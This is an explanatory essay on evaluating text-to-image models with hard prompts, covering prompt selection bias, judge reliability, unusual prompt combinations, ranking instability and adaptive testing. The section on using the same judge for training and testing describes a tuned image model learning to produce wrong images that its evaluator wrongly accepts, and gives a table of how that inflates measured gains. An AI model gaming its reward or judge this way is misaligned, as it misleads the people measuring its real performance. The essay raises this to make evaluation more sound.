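Selecting prompts for their low scores can create a false gain through regression to the mean. Suppose a model draws each of 800 prompts correctly half of the time, so that no prompt is harder than another. A tester makes four images per prompt and keeps the prompts with no correct image, which will number about 50 by chance. These prompts score 0%, but new images for them from the same model will score about 50%. A tester who used the first score as the baseline would report a 50-point gain for a model that hadn't changed. With 64 images per prompt, keeping the 50 lowest-scoring prompts would still produce a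 false gain of about 12 points.

Yu and Lu avoided this mistake by using the 64 images only to choose the prompts, then scoring new images from every model, including the untuned one. Bad luck in the first round therefore can't inflate the gains. It is an even less likely explanation for the result on Qwen-Image-2512, which wasn't used to choose the prompts.

Keeping the prompts with the most variable scores also removes those on which FLUX.2-dev always fails, so these 50 are not the hardest in GenEval 2. The model often fails on them but sometimes does much better. Reinforcement learning works by making occasional successes more common, so gains on these prompts probably overstate the gains on prompts that the model never gets right. The selection should help both Flow-GRPO and CAST, so it makes the size of their gains more doubtful than the ratio between them.

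The ratios are also imprecise. For one version of FLUX.2-dev, the score on the hard subset had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across four sets of images, compared with at most 0.6 for any version of either model on the full test. If two methods gain 2 and 6 points, the ratio is 3, but an error of one point in the smaller gain would make it 2 or 6.

### Using the same judge for training and testing

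CAST used Qwen3-VL-8B to choose the hard prompts, supply the reward and score the final images. A model tuned this way can learn to produce images that Qwen3-VL-8B wrongly accepts.

| | Untuned | Tuned, judge equally reliable | Tuned, model exploits the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct images | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Correct images accepted | 54 | 63 | 63 |
| Wrong images accepted | 8 of 40 | 6 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
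| Measured score | 62% | 69% | 78% |

The true gain is 10 points in both cases. If the judge's error rates stay the same, it measures a gain of 7 points, so an imperfect judge doesn't necessarily overstate a tuned model's improvement. If the model learns which wrong images the judge accepts, the judge measures a gain of 16 points.

Comparing CAST with Flow-GRPO doesn't cancel this bias, even though both used the same judge in training. A method that is better at raising the judge's score may also be better at exploiting its mistakes. The choice of prompts could add to the bias, because a prompt can score low when the judge often rejects correct images for it. Generating new images doesn't remove this error.

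CAST raised both models' scores by about 0.6 points on Qwen-Image-Bench, a test of overall image quality, so there is no sign that the images got worse in general. But that test doesn't check the counts and positions in the GenEval 2 images, and no people rated those images. Wang and Ying rescored their images with a judge from another model family, and doing the same here would help. Until someone does, the best-supported conclusion is that CAST raises this judge's score more efficiently than Flow-GRPO does.

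### Judge errors on complex images

One objection to hard tests is that crowded or unusual pictures are harder to judge as well as harder to draw. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 27 types of failure, with 25 to 30 handwritten prompts for each type and images from five models. People labelled every image. On prompts that some models got right and others got wrong, VQAScore matched the human labels on 57.7% of images. The paper's own judge, which uses a specific question about each picture and compares the answer with the prompt, matched them on 67.4%.

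Agreement with people depended on the type of failure. VQAScore reached 84% on matching colours to objects but less than 30% on written text. Hayes and colleagues report near-human performance for their own judge on counting and long text, but all five image models failed every prompt in both categories. A judge that rejected everything would therefore have agreed with people perfectly.

These figures show that judges can be unreliable on hard prompts, but they don't isolate the effect of crowding, because judge errors can build up over more requirements even if crowding has no effect. Under the p^k rule, a judge that answers 95% of questions correctly will pass a flawless picture 86% of the time when there are three requirements, but only 60% of the time when there are ten.

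The per-requirement score avoids this compounding, since a perfect model would score 95% however many requirements a prompt had. Better questions also help. Hayes and colleagues found that for some types of failure, judges did worse when they could see the original prompt, because they tended to confirm that the picture matched it. Asking "How many dogs are there?" is therefore safer than asking whether the picture shows three dogs. GenOlympiad's judge, which marks its evidence on the picture, shows that a hard test can have a reliable judge.

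### Unusual combinations

Few people ask for metal croissants or for "a plastic horse under a glass raccoon", another GenEval 2 prompt, so a model could fail these prompts and still handle real requests well. But a model is unlikely to have seen such scenes in training, so success on these prompts is better evidence that it can combine requirements.

CompAlign gives a rough idea of how much an ordinary setting helps. Some of its prompts put coloured objects in a kitchen or bathroom where they would naturally appear, and others give no setting. The scores are averages for the nine untuned models.

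| Models | No setting | Bathroom | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2 and XL | 39% | 59% | 68% |
| Six newer models | 84% | 81% | 86% |

The older models did much better in ordinary settings, while the newer ones did about equally well in all settings. Random combinations may therefore understate the practical ability of weak models more than that of strong ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because each room has about five test prompts.

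A hard prompt can also describe an ordinary scene. Hayes and colleagues based their categories on users' complaints. One prompt asks for exactly two red apples and three yellow bananas on a plate, and none of the five models drew it correctly.

### Rankings that change with the prompts

Replacing an easy test with a single hard one may change how models rank without making the ranking more accurate. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people rate four image models on two sets of about 1,000 prompts each. They sampled one set from existing collections and wrote most of the other with a language model, to cover 12 skills in a controlled way. The table gives average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two of the rating methods. In the first, people mark which words of the prompt the image matches, and in the second, they answer questions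 about the image.

| Model | Existing prompts, words | Existing prompts, questions | Skill prompts, words | Skill prompts, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Muse | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Imagen | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

SDXL has the highest average on the existing prompts, and Muse has the highest on the skill prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.5 comes second or last on the existing prompts, depending only on how people rate the images.

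Statistical tests make the disagreement smaller. Wiles and colleagues counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in a thousand tests. By that standard, Muse and SDXL perform similarly on the existing prompts, and Muse is the best model overall. When the researchers kept only the prompts on which raters agreed, all the rating methods ranked the models in the same order on the skill prompts. But the researchers warn that these remaining prompts may be easier.

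Neither set consists only of hard prompts, so these results are a reason to use several prompt sets, whether easy or hard, but they aren't evidence against hard prompts in particular.

### Adaptive testing

A fixed test can also be too hard to be informative. None of the five models in *FineGRAIN* correctly wrote a 50-token text in a picture, so that part of the test can't rank them. In *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators*, Chen, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by having a language model repeatedly add requirements to prompts. They gave eight image models the same prompts and scored the results with VQAScore. After 12 rounds, 86% of all scores were 0.1 or lower, and the gap between the best and worst models had shrunk by more than half.

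Adaptive testing adjusts the prompts to each model's results. Mi, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Visual Assessment for Text-to-Image Generation Models*, start with a topic such as spatial relationships. GPT-3.5 writes five prompts, the image model draws four pictures for each, and people mark every picture pass or fail. GPT-3.5 then uses the results to propose three narrower topics, such as the relative sizes of animals, and the process repeats. A full test has 13 topics and 65 prompts.

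Mi and colleagues compared the adaptive prompts with 65 prompts that GPT-3.5 wrote without seeing any results. They counted a prompt as a failure if fewer than three-quarters of its pictures passed. The adaptive prompts produced up to 2.56 times as many failures, with the highest ratio on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the weakest of the four models. Pictures with visible defects failed even when they matched the prompt.

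The disadvantage is that each model is tested on different prompts. Two models with 20 failures each may not be equally good if one had harder prompts. Different measures can also rank the same two models differently. In this study, Stable Diffusion 3 had more failed prompts than SDXL, but a larger share of its pictures passed.

Chen and colleagues tried to rank image models fairly with adaptive tests. Their system halves a prompt's complexity when the model scores below 0.2 and adds requirements when it scores above 0.6. This kept the share of scores at or below 0.1 near 30%, however long the test ran. Because a weak model could then score well on easy prompts, they weighted each score by the number of words in its prompt.

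With 20 prompts per model, the adaptive ranking ordered 76% to 81% of model pairs the same way as three established benchmarks, depending on the benchmark and judge. Agreement was slightly higher, at 79% to 84%, when every model got the same increasingly hard prompts. The adaptive tests still separated the strongest models from the weakest, but models in the middle moved by up to two places. Prompt length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, as the comparisons of short and long prompts showed, although here the extra words usually added requirements.

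A developer could use adaptive testing to find prompts that one model fails, then give those prompts to every model. This allows a comparison on the same prompts, but it disadvantages the model used to find them. To avoid that bias, the developer could find prompts with several models and compare only models that weren't used in the search.
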